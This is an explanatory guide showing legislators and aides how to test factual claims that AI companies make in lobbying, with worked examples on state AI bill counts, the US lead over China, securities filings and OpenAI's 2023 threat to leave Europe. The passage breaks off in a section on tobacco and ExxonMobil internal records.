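# How policymakers can test self-serving factual claims by AI developers

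## What AI developers tell governments, and why the claims need checking

AI developers are the companies that build general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Like other industries, they lobby governments, and they often support their requests with factual claims about how many engineers the country lacks, how close Chinese models are to catching up, how much electricity the next data centres will need, or what a proposed rule would cost. Legislators and regulators often have to act on these claims with little independent information.

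A self-serving claim is a factual statement that would benefit the speaker if others accepted it. Such a claim may be true or false. A company that cannot find engineers has a reason to report a shortage, and so does a company that merely wants cheaper ones. A policy request is the decision the speaker wants from government. Keeping the claim and the request separate helps because a true claim may give the request little support, and a sensible request may be supported by a bad claim.

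### Four families of claims

Most of the factual claims that developers make to governments are about talent, the race with China, computing power and electricity, or the harm that regulation would do.

In October 2026 the US Labor Department suspended the first step of the green-card process for eight employers, including Microsoft. Vice President JD Vance accused Microsoft of using H-1B visas (temporary visas for skilled workers) to avoid hiring Americans at higher salaries. IANS's *Microsoft’s Brad Smith hits back at Vance over H-1B, green-card curbs* (2026) reports that Smith, Microsoft's president, warned against signals that would send "the most talented next wave" of AI software engineers "to other countries", and asked the White House to "look again". Microsoft added that it had filed about 6,000 H-1B applications in the last fiscal year and that 80% of them extended or changed the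 status of people it already employed. That figure partly answers Vance's accusation, but it does not show how many engineers would go abroad, which is the claim that bears on the suspension. Vance's accusation also needs checking, because the government had charged none of the eight companies when IANS reported.

Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, told the Aspen Security Forum in July 2026 that the United States led China by six to nine months in frontier models, meaning models at or near the highest general capability available. "We actually do have a pretty good handle on the lead," he said (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). Anthropic was urging tighter export controls at the time. Chhabra blamed the narrow lead on distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, and said the lead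 could have been a year to 18 months without it.

Claims about computing power and electricity usually support requests for faster permits. Anthropic wrote in *Thoughts on America’s AI Action Plan*, its response to the White House's 2025 strategy, that without enough domestic energy American developers "may be forced to relocate operations overseas", and it backed quicker approval of data centres and power supply. OpenAI (2025) made a similar case to the White House science office, calling electricity a "strategic asset" on which the American lead in AI depends.

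The fourth family consists of predictions that rules will cause damage. In early September 2026 the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association whose members include Google, OpenAI and Nvidia, asked Congress to remove three bills on chip exports from the annual defence bill. *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips* (Curi, 2026) quotes ITI's spokesperson as saying that the bills "undermine the American tech stack", roughly the chips, software and services that US companies sell. One of the bills would give Congress up to 18 months to review certain chip licences, which ITI called "an eternity". Companies make similar claims about the number of AI bills in state legislatures when they ask for preemption, a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject.

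### Channels, and the records they leave

Sworn testimony leaves the fullest record. Congressional committees generally publish transcripts of their open hearings, and members can follow up on vague answers. A witness who knowingly lies under oath on a material point commits a crime. Committees do not swear in every witness, so an aide should check beforehand whether a witness will be sworn in.

Before a US agency issues a regulation, it normally publishes a proposal and collects written comments in a public file, the docket. In August 2026 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) proposed a fee of $103,265 on every H-1B petition that falls under the annual quota. Shen (2026) objected for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comment to DHS’s NPRM Imposing Fee of $103,265*, citing a study in which every 100 additional H-1B workers supported 183 additional American jobs. Anyone can look up that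 study and check whether it applies to the proposed fee. Other submissions are harder to find. When the White House invited proposals for its AI Action Plan in early 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google published theirs, but Meta did not publicise its own, as Meyer (2025) noted at the time in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation*.

A commissioned study is research that a party with a stake in the result pays for, and it often accompanies a comment. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, opposed the same visa fee, arguing that it would weaken American leadership in AI. CCIA (2026) also used a study from its own research centre, which found that the fee would cost the Treasury more than it raised if filings fell by more than about a quarter. The study is public, and readers can see that its result depends on how far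 filings would fall. The Chamber's letter cites DHS's own account that an earlier $100,000 payment cut H-1B filings from applicants abroad by more than 90%. However, that payment and the proposed fee do not cover the same petitions, so the fee would not necessarily cause the same drop.

Private briefings leave the least public record of what developers tell governments. *AI Lobby Expands* explains that organisations must file a disclosure form every quarter if they discuss specific laws and regulations with decision makers or their staffs. The forms list the subjects discussed and the amounts spent. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed $1.2 million of lobbying in the second quarter of 2026 on copyright, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity and privacy. The entry doesn't show what OpenAI's lobbyists claimed about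 any of these subjects. Henshall (2024) reported in *TIME* that many companies sounded cooperative about regulation in public but tended to argue for permissive or voluntary rules in closed-door meetings. An aide who hears a useful number in a briefing should ask for it in writing, with its source, before repeating it.

Advertising reaches legislators through voters. Much of it is funded through super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates, and "dark money" groups, which do not disclose their donors. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counted more than $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors to such groups ahead of the 2026 midterm elections. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) described how some of this money, spent by super PACs that OpenAI and the investment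 firm Andreessen Horowitz backed, went toward blocking state AI rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them. The advertisements are public, but the factual claims in them often have no named author whom a committee could question, and the donors may be secret.

### Why government depends on the companies

AI developers know much more than the governments they deal with, a severe case of what economists call information asymmetry. The developers hold the salary records, power contracts, customer account logs and results from unreleased models. Chhabra said that Anthropic was shutting down accounts involved in distillation "on the order of millions of accounts per week", and only Anthropic can count them. Smith complained that someone had failed to inform Vance accurately "about our numbers". Microsoft is the best source for those numbers, although immigration agencies hold part of them.

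The gap in expertise between AI developers and government affects legislatures most. Few offices have anyone who can judge a forecast of training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model), and the people who can are often paid by a developer. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) described a Congress struggling with AI policy in September 2026, when the only action it could plausibly take before the November elections was one limited measure on consumer electricity costs.

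Discounting everything AI companies say would be a mistake, because they are often the best source and sometimes the only one. But a company would make a profitable claim in much the same words whether or not it was true, so the statement alone tells officials very little. Officials learn more from evidence that would look different if the claim were false. For example, they can test a claim that engineers are scarce by looking at wages, which rise in a shortage and stay flat otherwise.

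### The scale of lobbying, and who is on which side

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying from July to September 2026, 23% more than in the previous quarter and 61% more than a year earlier. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, gives these totals, based on the latest disclosure forms. The three companies have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. The older technology companies spend more. Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, the most of any large technology company, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). In 2025, Meta spent $26.29 million, Amazon $17.89 million and Alphabet, Google's parent, $13.10 million, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*.

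These company totals cover lobbying on every subject. Meta's lobbyists, for example, also work on child safety and privacy. Henshall wrote in 2024 that nobody knew how much of the money concerned AI. Two other figures measure AI lobbying more closely. Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) reported that Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025. Moore's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026) summarised a report by the consumer group Public Citizen, which found that more than one in four federal lobbyists worked on AI in 2025.

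AI companies lobby for more than one purpose, and they sometimes oppose one another. PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* reports that Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group, told the *Financial Times* that the effort was as much about deterring regulation as about winning government support for the industry. Anthropic supported all three of the chip bills that ITI attacked, and left the association over them. ITI then said that its membership was "aligned" against the bills, but that membership no longer included Anthropic. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI was the strongest supporter of bipartisan talks on AI legislation in the Senate Commerce Committee. Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups were sceptical, and feared that the talks would let the industry police itself.

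Disputes between developers help officials check claims, because a rival has both the knowledge and the motive to point out an error. Agreement among developers is weaker evidence than it seems. Just Security compared submissions on the AI Action Plan and found concern about China's rapid progress in nearly all of them, but nearly every developer gains if officials share that concern.

Lobbying for regulation can also be self-serving. Export controls hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, and Anthropic, unlike Nvidia, does not depend on selling chips. The recording industry's trade association paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government, and its members stand to lose from widespread use of AI. Nonprofit advocates have causes to advance too. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no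 regulation". His statement has some basis in fact but is too strong. The same article notes that some of the companies favour more oversight, and Campaign Legal Center lists Anthropic, which has split from OpenAI and Google over safety legislation, among the large election donors.

### Four ways a claim can fail

Steinhauser's claim is exaggerated rather than false, so it calls for a different response than a false claim would. Chhabra's remarks about the lead over China can illustrate all four faults. The faults below are possibilities to check, not findings about what Chhabra said.

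- The claim would be false if Chinese models matched the American ones on the agreed tests within, say, a month. An official should then set it aside and ask how the company came by its figure.
- It would be exaggerated if there were a lead but a smaller one, or if the six to nine months held for some abilities and not for others. Chhabra called the figure "kind of an average", so the spread around it matters. An official can keep the corrected number and ask whether the request still makes sense with it.
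- The claim could be true but irrelevant. Suppose the lead is exactly as stated. Chhabra's explanation for its size was distillation, and the export bills restrict chips and chipmaking equipment. The figure supports those bills only if a shortage of chips is also what holds Chinese developers back. That may well be so, but the length of the lead does not establish it.
- Part of it may be untestable. A lead of a year to 18 months in a world without distillation is a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened otherwise, and nobody can observe it directly. The millions of closed accounts are another matter. Outsiders cannot check that number today, but an auditor with access to Anthropic's logs could.

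True but irrelevant claims probably deserve more attention than they get. A company with competent lawyers will seldom make a false statement in writing. Fact-checkers look for false statements, so they will miss a correct number that doesn't support the company's request.

### The order of work

Checking a claim works best in a fixed order, because the early steps take little effort and often settle the question. The steps for Smith's warning about engineers leaving for other countries would be as follows.

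1. Restate the claim so that some result could refute it: how many AI engineers, at which employers, take jobs abroad in the year after the suspension, compared with the year before.
2. Compare the claim with what Microsoft tells its investors and with where it is opening jobs.
3. Check the evidence that came with the claim, including who paid for it.
4. Run the test that fits the family. For talent that means wages and vacancies; a claim about China or about electricity needs other measurements.
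5. Obtain the data that only the company holds, by asking first and by legal power if asking fails.
6. Question the witness, and hear a rival or an independent expert who can contradict the answers.
7. Decide. Votes and deadlines seldom wait for complete evidence, so the decision should allow for the chance that the claim is wrong.
8. Follow up on a date set in advance, and write down whether the engineers left.

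## Restating a claim so that it can be tested

A testable statement restates a claim with a quantity, a population, a period, a comparison and a result that would refute it. Few claims reach officials in that form. Persuasive sentences often combine a number that anyone can look up with a prediction that nobody can check yet, and readers who confirm the number may accept the prediction too.

### The procedure

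1. Copy the claim word for word, with the speaker, the date and the occasion. "Introduced", "considered" and "passed" describe different sets of bills, and a paraphrase easily blurs them.
2. Name the policy request, also in the speaker's words where possible. A number that supports a narrow request may do nothing for a broad one.
3. Split the claim into its parts. One sentence can hold a fact, a cause (one thing produced another), a forecast and a value judgement about what government ought to do. Evidence can settle the fact and sometimes the cause. A forecast has to wait for its date, and the value judgement is the legislator's job.
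4. Give each part except the value judgement a quantity, a population, a period and a comparison. If the speaker offers no comparison, ask for one, because a total means little on its own.
5. Write down what result would refute each part before looking at the data. Anyone who sets the threshold afterwards can put it wherever the numbers already are. That includes an aide whose member has taken a side.
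6. Assume the claim is true exactly as stated, and ask whether the request would follow. If it would not, more work on the number is wasted.

### The claim that states proposed over 1,000 AI bills

In 2025, supporters of preemption centred their case on the number of state AI bills. In March, OpenAI asked the White House for relief from "781 and counting" state bills. By May, Frazier and Thierer's *1,000 AI Bills* (2025) was urging Congress to override state AI laws or pause new ones. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) later told the White House that more than 1,100 bills were "creating a large barrier to AI adoption".

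The version tested here comes from *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a White House fact sheet on the executive order against state AI laws that President Trump signed that December. The fact sheet says that state legislatures "have introduced over 1,000 different AI bills" and that the result is "a patchwork of rules, disclosures, and reporting requirements". It calls for a federal framework that would "preempt State AI laws that stifle innovation".

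The House of Representatives had approved a much broader request in May. Its bill would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems (Poynter, 2025). The Senate rejected that moratorium.

All four kinds of statement appear in the fact sheet. The number of bills is a fact, and the patchwork that they supposedly create is a cause. The forecast is that lower compliance costs will "enhance innovation". The value judgement is that the most restrictive states should not "dictate national AI policy". The first three parts need restating:

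- **Fact:** state legislators introduced more than 1,000 separate bills on AI during 2025, compared with 635 in 2024. A tracker with a published definition would refute this if it found fewer than 1,000 after removing duplicates.
- **Cause:** those bills became laws that put differing duties on the same company for the same activity. It would fail if a company that met the strictest state's law also met all the others.
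- **Forecast:** if Congress overrides the laws, American AI companies will do more of something measurable, by some date, than they would have done otherwise. The White House named neither the measure nor the date, so this part is not yet testable.

### What the counts show

The number is mostly right. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation for its clients, had found 1,136 AI-related bills by 21 November 2025 (*2025 Enacted AI Laws*, 2025). Of these, 136 had become law, and 26 of the laws put mandates on private companies that build AI or use it in their business. Most of the others restricted deepfakes (65 laws) or covered only government's own use of AI (19). By the end of the year, the totals had reached 1,208 bills, 144 laws and 28 laws with mandates on private companies, according to MultiState's *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025*.

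The Institute for Family Studies, a think tank, used MultiState's November figures against the White House. Its memo, *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026), said the 26 laws "directly regulated AI companies". That is also too strong, because MultiState lists 16 of them as rules for businesses that use AI, such as health insurers and food delivery platforms. One of the other ten is an Oregon law that bars nonhumans from using nursing titles. Hayden also read 276 AI-related state laws from 2023 to 2025 and found that 33 of them, from 12 states, set rules for developers or users of AI.

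In *Debunking The Deregulators*, written for the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, Winters and Weiland (2025) used a Vanderbilt University database to count the state AI bills active in 2025. They found 1,065, of which governors had signed 219 by mid-August. They also used a tracker from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), which lists only bills that apply to private organisations across sectors. It listed 56 bills, of which 6 had passed. Winters and Weiland treated the 846 unsigned bills in the Vanderbilt database as dead, which was premature because seven states were still in session in late November.

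While Congress was debating the moratorium, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, examined the state bills in *Mythbusting the supposed "1,000+ AI state bills that would hobble innovation"*. He estimated that roughly 40% were not really about AI and that roughly 90% of the rest put no specific requirements on developers, which would leave about 60 of 1,000 bills. He also estimated that roughly 80% of state bills fail, so about a dozen of the 60 would become law. He said he would be surprised if more than 40 or so of the bills proposed in a year mattered for frontier development. These are one person's rounded judgements, but the narrower trackers give totals of the same order of magnitude.

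Two of those narrower counts come from research organisations. *How different states are approaching AI* (Dawson, Desouza and colleagues, 2025) uses data from the Brookings Institution. *The State of State AI* (Future of Privacy Forum, 2025) covers only bills that could affect how private companies develop or deploy AI.

| Source | What it covers | 2025 data as of | Bills | Became law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
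| Winters and Weiland, Vanderbilt data | AI bills of every kind | 11 August | 1,065 | 219 |
| MultiState | AI-related bills, broadly defined | End of year | 1,208 | 144 |
| Dawson and colleagues | Brookings' own selection | 27 June | 260 | 22 |
| Future of Privacy Forum | Bills that could affect private developers and users | Autumn | 210 | 20 (including bills awaiting signature) |
| Winters and Weiland, IAPP data | General rules for private organisations | July | 56 | 6 |

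The counts differ mostly because they use different definitions. MultiState's count covers study committees, self-driving cars, facial recognition and budget items that subsidise AI. It also includes "right to compute" laws, which protect companies from regulation, so the total that supporters of preemption cite as a burden contains laws that favour the industry. The date also matters, because legislatures kept introducing and passing bills after the summer counts.

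Duplicates are a third cause. New York and several other states often introduce two companion bills to pass one law. MultiState merged New York's pairs in its list of laws but counted them separately in its total of bills introduced. New York also had more AI bills than any other state, so the White House's word "different" is doubtful.

The number of AI bills is not small, and it nearly doubled in a year, but comparisons make it look less alarming. About 12% of the 2025 bills became law, and MultiState puts the usual rate for state bills at under 15%. Winters and Weiland add that state legislatures handle nearly 250,000 bills a year, which makes AI bills about 0.4% of the total. Frazier and Thierer called the interest in AI unprecedented "compared with previous technologies" but gave no count for any earlier technology, which their claim needs.

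### Why a short list of laws does not settle the matter

A count of laws gives Oregon's rule on nursing titles the same weight as California's SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish and implement a safety framework. Frazier and Thierer argued that an earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would in effect have set the rules for AI development nationwide because many leading developers work in California. Their argument would hold even if only one state passed such a law. New York has since enacted a frontier law too, and Illinois legislators passed one in 2026 that adds yearly outside audits, as Brennen (2026) reported in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*.

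The total has also kept growing. The law firm Goodwin's *Congress and State Lawmakers Are Racing to Keep Up With AI* (2026) put it at more than 1,500 bills by mid-June 2026. Some of those may have carried over from 2025, which 23 states allow, according to MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*. But the number of bills was a poor guide to the number of laws. Brennen counted 109 new AI laws by 1 July 2026, down from 121 by the same date in 2025, and only 29 states had passed any, down from 39. He thinks federal pressure may have discouraged some states.

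Someone can accept the low counts and still expect a patchwork of state law. Winters and Weiland report that Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, said only a few dozen of the 1,000 bills were substantive regulation. Yet in *The AI Patchwork Emerges*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Ball judged a true patchwork possible and "perhaps even likely".

Industry groups have since made the claim easier to test. In its December 2026 review of state AI legislation, CCIA mainly complained that companies face "varying definitions, obligations, and enforcement standards" from one state to the next. An official can check this by comparing the laws.

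### The corrected claim, and the evidence it still needs

On MultiState's year-end figures, the White House's claim would read as follows:

In 2025 state legislators introduced about 1,200 bills broadly related to AI, nearly twice as many as in 2024. About 144 became law. Of these, 28 put duties on private companies that build or use AI, mostly in a single industry or for a single use. California and New York also enacted safety rules for frontier developers.

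Counting cannot show whether laws conflict, so it cannot test the claim that they form a patchwork. Testing that claim requires comparing the texts and sorting the duties into those that match, those that add to one another and those that a company cannot meet together. Software can help with the first pass. The ACLU (2026) and researchers at Brown University used computational methods to compare 1,804 state and federal AI bills and to track how proposals changed over time and across states. Adler asked critics of state regulation to point to the contradictions directly, and policymakers can fairly ask the same of any witness who uses the word "patchwork".

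The laws passed so far include both matching and additional duties. States passed 14 laws on companion chatbots (AI products that simulate a relationship) in the first half of 2026, and Brennen found that most of them built on California's and New York's 2025 laws. The audits that Illinois requires add to California's requirements, and nothing suggests that a developer would breach California's law by hiring an auditor.

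Laws on automated decisions about jobs or loans differ more. Goodwin notes that some apply where the software is a "substantial factor" in the decision, while Colorado's amended law has a lower threshold. The same hiring tool could fall under one law and outside another. A company could follow the stricter rule everywhere, but a claim about the cost of doing so needs its own evidence. Frazier and Thierer warned of a worse case, in which developers need different auditors in different states to judge them on different metrics. That would be a patchwork on almost any definition, but it would require several states to pass audit laws with incompatible standards.

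The last step is to ask whether the request would follow if the original claim were entirely true. A thousand conflicting rules for AI developers would be a good reason for a single federal rule on the same subjects, but a poor reason to stop states enforcing deepfake laws, which the House moratorium could have done. The White House order partly reflects this distinction, since the federal law it calls for would leave alone lawful state rules on child safety, data-centre infrastructure and government's own use of AI (Hendrix, 2025, *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation*). The University of Florida Public Utility Center's *Mapping State AI Regulation in 2025* (2026) sorted the year's bills by theme and put 223 under public-sector governance and 72 under child safety. Nearly 300 of the bills in the headline number therefore fall roughly within subjects that the order would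 leave to the states.

The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft from June 2026, makes a narrower request. It would override certain state laws on AI development for three years, so the relevant evidence is the handful of frontier laws, not the 1,500 bills. Correcting the patchwork claim also does not defeat the case for preemption. Hayden, who rejects the claim, accepts that a federal standard with a properly tailored override could be useful. The dispute is also partly about values, which a recount would not settle. Tech Policy Press' *Debunking Myths About AI Laws and the Proposed Moratorium* treats the same 1,000 bills as "evidence of proper state governing".

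### Two mistakes in restating

One mistake is to restate a claim in a form that is easier to refute than what the speaker meant. Hayden concluded that 33 laws hardly amounted to "a dangerous 'patchwork' of '1,200' laws". But David Sacks, the White House adviser who gave that figure, had spoken of 1,200 bills. When Trump signed the order, Sacks said that over 1,000 bills were going through the legislatures and that over 100 had passed. Hayden's evidence does count against Sacks's other remark, that the states were running "in 50 different directions", and he would have done better to challenge only that. Policymakers can guard against this mistake by sending the restated claim to the speaker and asking whether it is accurate. If the speaker objects, the objection will usually contain a more precise version.

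The opposite mistake is to accept a claim so vague that nothing could refute it. Senator Ted Cruz said in June 2025 that a 50-state patchwork would "drive AI development out of America" and cause the country to "lose the AI race to China". He gave no date and didn't say whether losing meant a smaller market share, a military disadvantage or something else, so he could call almost any later outcome a loss or a narrow escape. An aide could make the first half of the claim testable by asking Cruz's office which companies would move what work abroad, and by when.

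Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told senators that it was hard to imagine "how to comply with 50 different sets of regulation". He was describing a situation that did not exist, so it would be more useful to ask which state laws bind OpenAI today and which of them conflict.

Supporters of state regulation also make vague claims. Pete Furlong of the Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group, answered the argument about China by saying that designing AI for safety would promote trust and long-term adoption. He did not specify a measure of trust or a time period. If a speaker on either side cannot supply the missing details when asked, the official should record the statement as an opinion and give it no weight as evidence.

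## Comparing the claim with what the company says and does elsewhere

Officials can learn very little from a claim alone. Once it has a testable form, the next step is to check whether the company acts as though it believes the claim. Officials can compare the claim with what the company tells investors, whom it hires, where it opens offices and what it records internally. Much of this is public, so a first comparison may take only an afternoon.

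### How far a bare assertion should move a listener

Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a belief when new evidence arrives. In its odds form it needs one multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Odds of 1 to 1 are the same as a probability of 50%.

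Suppose an aide thinks there is a 50% chance of a talent shortage before hearing a company claim there is one. Suppose also that the company would make this claim 95% of the time in a real shortage and 80% of the time without one, because it wants more visas either way. The likelihood ratio is 95 ÷ 80, or about 1.19, so the claim should raise the aide's estimate only to about 54%.

Now suppose the company tells investors that unfilled posts delayed a product, a statement it would make 90% of the time in a shortage and 20% of the time otherwise. The ratio is 4.5, so the aide's belief should rise to 82%. Nobody can measure such percentages exactly, but the aide needs only a rough estimate of how likely the company would have been to say the same thing if there were no shortage.

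A company's silence can be more informative than a complaint. The company in the first example stays silent 5% of the time when there is a shortage and 20% of the time when there is none. If it has a chance to complain and doesn't, the ratio is 5 ÷ 20, so the aide's belief that there is a shortage should fall from 50% to 20%.

The same statement from several companies is weaker evidence than it seems, because companies with the same interest and the same trade association don't decide independently what to say. If five companies did make the first statement independently, multiplying the five ratios would raise the aide's estimate to about 70%. Because they don't, the right figure is nearer 54%. The same applies to the warnings about China that nearly every developer sent to the White House in 2025.

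### Cheap talk and costly signals

Cheap talk is a statement for which the speaker faces no penalty if it proves false. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gives the standard model. A sender knows a fact and sends a message about it to a receiver, who then acts on the message. In the paper's main example, the fact is a number between 0 and 1. The receiver wants an action that matches the number, while the sender wants one that is higher by a fixed amount, called the bias.

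In this example, the number is the severity of a shortage, and the sender is a company that wants a somewhat stronger response than the facts justify. If the bias is 0.05, the official can learn at most which of three bands the shortage falls in: below 0.13, from 0.13 to 0.47, or above 0.47. A more precise message would not be credible, because the company would overstate the severity. The bands widen in the direction of the company's bias, so the top band covers more than half the scale. If the bias reaches 0.25, the official learns nothing.

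The model leaves out some reasons real lobbyists have to be truthful. They may be under oath, and they usually want to meet with policymakers again. Their statements are therefore somewhat more credible than the model implies.

A costly signal is a statement or act that would leave the speaker worse off if the claim were false. Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) gives the classic example of a degree, which can tell employers something about applicants if it is harder for less able people to get. Lobbying and advertising budgets show only how much developers want a favorable decision, because they would spend the same amount whether their claims were true or false. But a company that says engineers are scarce and raises its pay offers by a third is spending money it could have saved if engineers were plentiful.

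### Securities filings

A company that sells shares to the US public must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Buyers can sue over a material falsehood or omission in it, and good faith is no defense for the company. Congress has shielded many forecasts by listed companies from such suits, but not those made in an initial public offering. An unsworn pitch to a congressional office carries no comparable risk.

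Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, is a useful document to compare with what the company tells government. According to its cover, the contents may change before the registration takes effect, so an official should quote the latest version.

Risk factors, the list of things that could hurt the business, make up about 30% of the 240,000-word filing, according to Chakravorti (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*. Jay Ritter, an expert on public offerings, told CBS News that companies planning to go public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. Leaving out a risk can bring a lawsuit, while listing one that never materialises seldom does. A company will therefore list a plausible risk whether it is serious or remote, so the likelihood ratio of a risk factor is close to 1. A developer that cites its own prospectus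 to support its testimony adds little evidence.

Other parts of a filing are more informative:

- A missing risk means something because omission is what brings liability. If a company tells a committee that a pending bill would wreck its business, the bill ought to appear among the risks.
- Statements about what has already happened carry more weight than statements about what "may" happen. A federal appeals court let investors sue Alphabet and Facebook over risk factors that presented past events as mere possibilities.
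- Claims of strength are useful when the company pleads weakness in Washington, since investors can sue if it overstates them.

In a 2023 letter to the Department of Homeland Security and the immigration service, Anthropic said that hiring AI experts was hard because of a "domestic shortage of qualified STEM workers" and the limits of the H-1B system. *Trump's immigration policy is so harmful to talent that Anthropic mentioned it* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) compares that letter with the 2026 filing, where Anthropic wrote that changes in immigration policy "may inhibit our ability to recruit and retain highly qualified employees". The claim in the filing is weaker, since it is about Anthropic's own recruiting, and any company that employs foreign engineers would include it.

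Anthropic also told investors that talent was "one of our most important advantages". This is consistent with the letter, because skilled people are only an advantage if rivals cannot easily hire them too. But it means Anthropic's own success or failure in hiring is a poor guide to the national market. Overall, the comparison does little to strengthen or weaken the shortage claim.

Anthropic told investors that stricter rules in the West might let rivals in less regulated regions innovate and scale faster, according to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026). This statement deserves little weight because it is a risk factor, though opponents of AI regulation, who make the same argument, may quote it as an admission by a company that favours regulation. The filing better supports one part of what Tarun Chhabra said in July about China's progress. Anthropic stated that third parties had already tried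 to copy or distil its models, which matches his account of distillation but does not help to test his estimate of how many months the United States had lost to it.

The filing is most useful on regulation, because it includes a dated event. In June 2026 the Commerce Department put worldwide export restrictions on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended all customer access and restored it after the department lifted the restrictions. An official can ask how long the suspension lasted and how much revenue the company lost, which isn't possible with a general warning that rules "could increase our compliance burdens".

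A filing can leave out risks to the public. Chakravorti points out that Anthropic's risk factors cover harm to other people only where it might become a cost to Anthropic. He found one passing mention of overreliance on AI and none of workers losing their skills. Companies that have never sold shares or bonds to the public generally don't make such filings, so officials have to rely more on what those companies do.

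### Conduct, and OpenAI's remark about leaving Europe

Threats to leave a jurisdiction suit this check because leaving takes preparation that outsiders can see. In May 2023 the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, and the draft could have put models such as GPT-4 in a "high risk" class with extra duties. Sam Altman told an audience at University College London that OpenAI would try to comply, but "if we can't, we'll cease operating," and that there were "technical limits to what's possible" (quoted most fully in ITPro's *Sam Altman reverses threat to ‘leave Europe’ over AI regulations*). *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Altman Warns* (Perrigo, 2023) broke the story on 24 May.

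Two days later Altman wrote that OpenAI was excited to keep operating in Europe and "of course" had "no plans to leave", as DW reported in *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation*. Kim van Sparrentak, a member of the European Parliament who worked on the law, had already said that lawmakers would not let Altman blackmail them. The Decoder (2023) took a milder view of the remark, arguing that Altman had stated the obvious, since any company stops operating where it cannot comply, and that OpenAI had never meant to hand Google a market of more than 500 million people.

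OpenAI's conduct before and after the remark supports that reading, because a company that expected to leave the EU would have had little reason to act as it did. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company took ChatGPT offline there. It made changes to satisfy the regulator and restored the service within about a month. In September 2023, less than four months after the London remark, OpenAI announced an office in Dublin. In July 2025, it agreed to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models.

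The record doesn't show that Altman's complaint about the draft was baseless. His threat was conditional, and the condition was never met, because lawmakers dropped the idea of treating all such models as high risk and gave them separate, lighter duties in the final Act. OpenAI had lobbied for this. In a 2022 paper that *TIME* obtained through freedom of information requests, the company told EU officials that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. The threat to leave was weak evidence, but OpenAI had a real objection to the classification, which officials could examine on its merits.

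A company's actions can also have several causes. OpenAI may have chosen Dublin for its engineers, taxes or customers, or because a base in Ireland simplifies dealings with European privacy regulators, in which case the office would be partly a result of regulation. Before drawing a conclusion from what a company did, an aide should write down the other reasons it might have had and ask whether the company would have done the same if its claim were false. For example, OpenAI's video generator, Sora, reached the EU more than two months after the United States, which is consistent with both a claim that European rules slow down releases and a shortage of computing power at launch.

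The same questions apply to Anthropic's 2025 warning that a lack of domestic energy might force developers to relocate overseas. Policymakers can compare that warning with where the company has agreed to buy computing power. These commitments totaled roughly $800 billion in the October filing.

### What the company knew

Statements to investors are also public, so the best comparison is with what people inside the company told one another before anyone asked. Enough internal documents survive from two older industries for outsiders to make this comparison.

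On 14 April 1994 the chief executives of seven American tobacco companies testified under oath before a House subcommittee that they each believed nicotine was not addictive. The general counsel of one of those companies, Brown & Williamson, had written in 1963 that "nicotine is addictive" and that the company was in the business of selling it. Within weeks, newspapers reported on thousands of pages of leaked Brown & Williamson documents. Later lawsuits forced the industry to release millions more.

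The Justice Department investigated the executives for perjury but did not charge them with it. They had testified about what they believed, so prosecutors would have had to prove that they believed otherwise. In a civil case, *United States v. Philip Morris* (2006), Judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the main cigarette makers had violated the federal racketeering law by deceiving the public for decades about matters including the health effects of smoking and the addictiveness of nicotine. Much of her opinion, which ran to more than 1,600 pages, compared the companies' public statements with their internal documents. An appeals court upheld most of her ruling in 2009.

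The second precedent allows a more exact comparison because the internal records contained numerical forecasts. For *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (*Science*, 2023), Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes gathered every global warming projection they could find that company scientists had recorded between 1977 and 2003, drawing on 32 internal documents and 72 scientific publications. They then compared the projections with the temperatures that followed.

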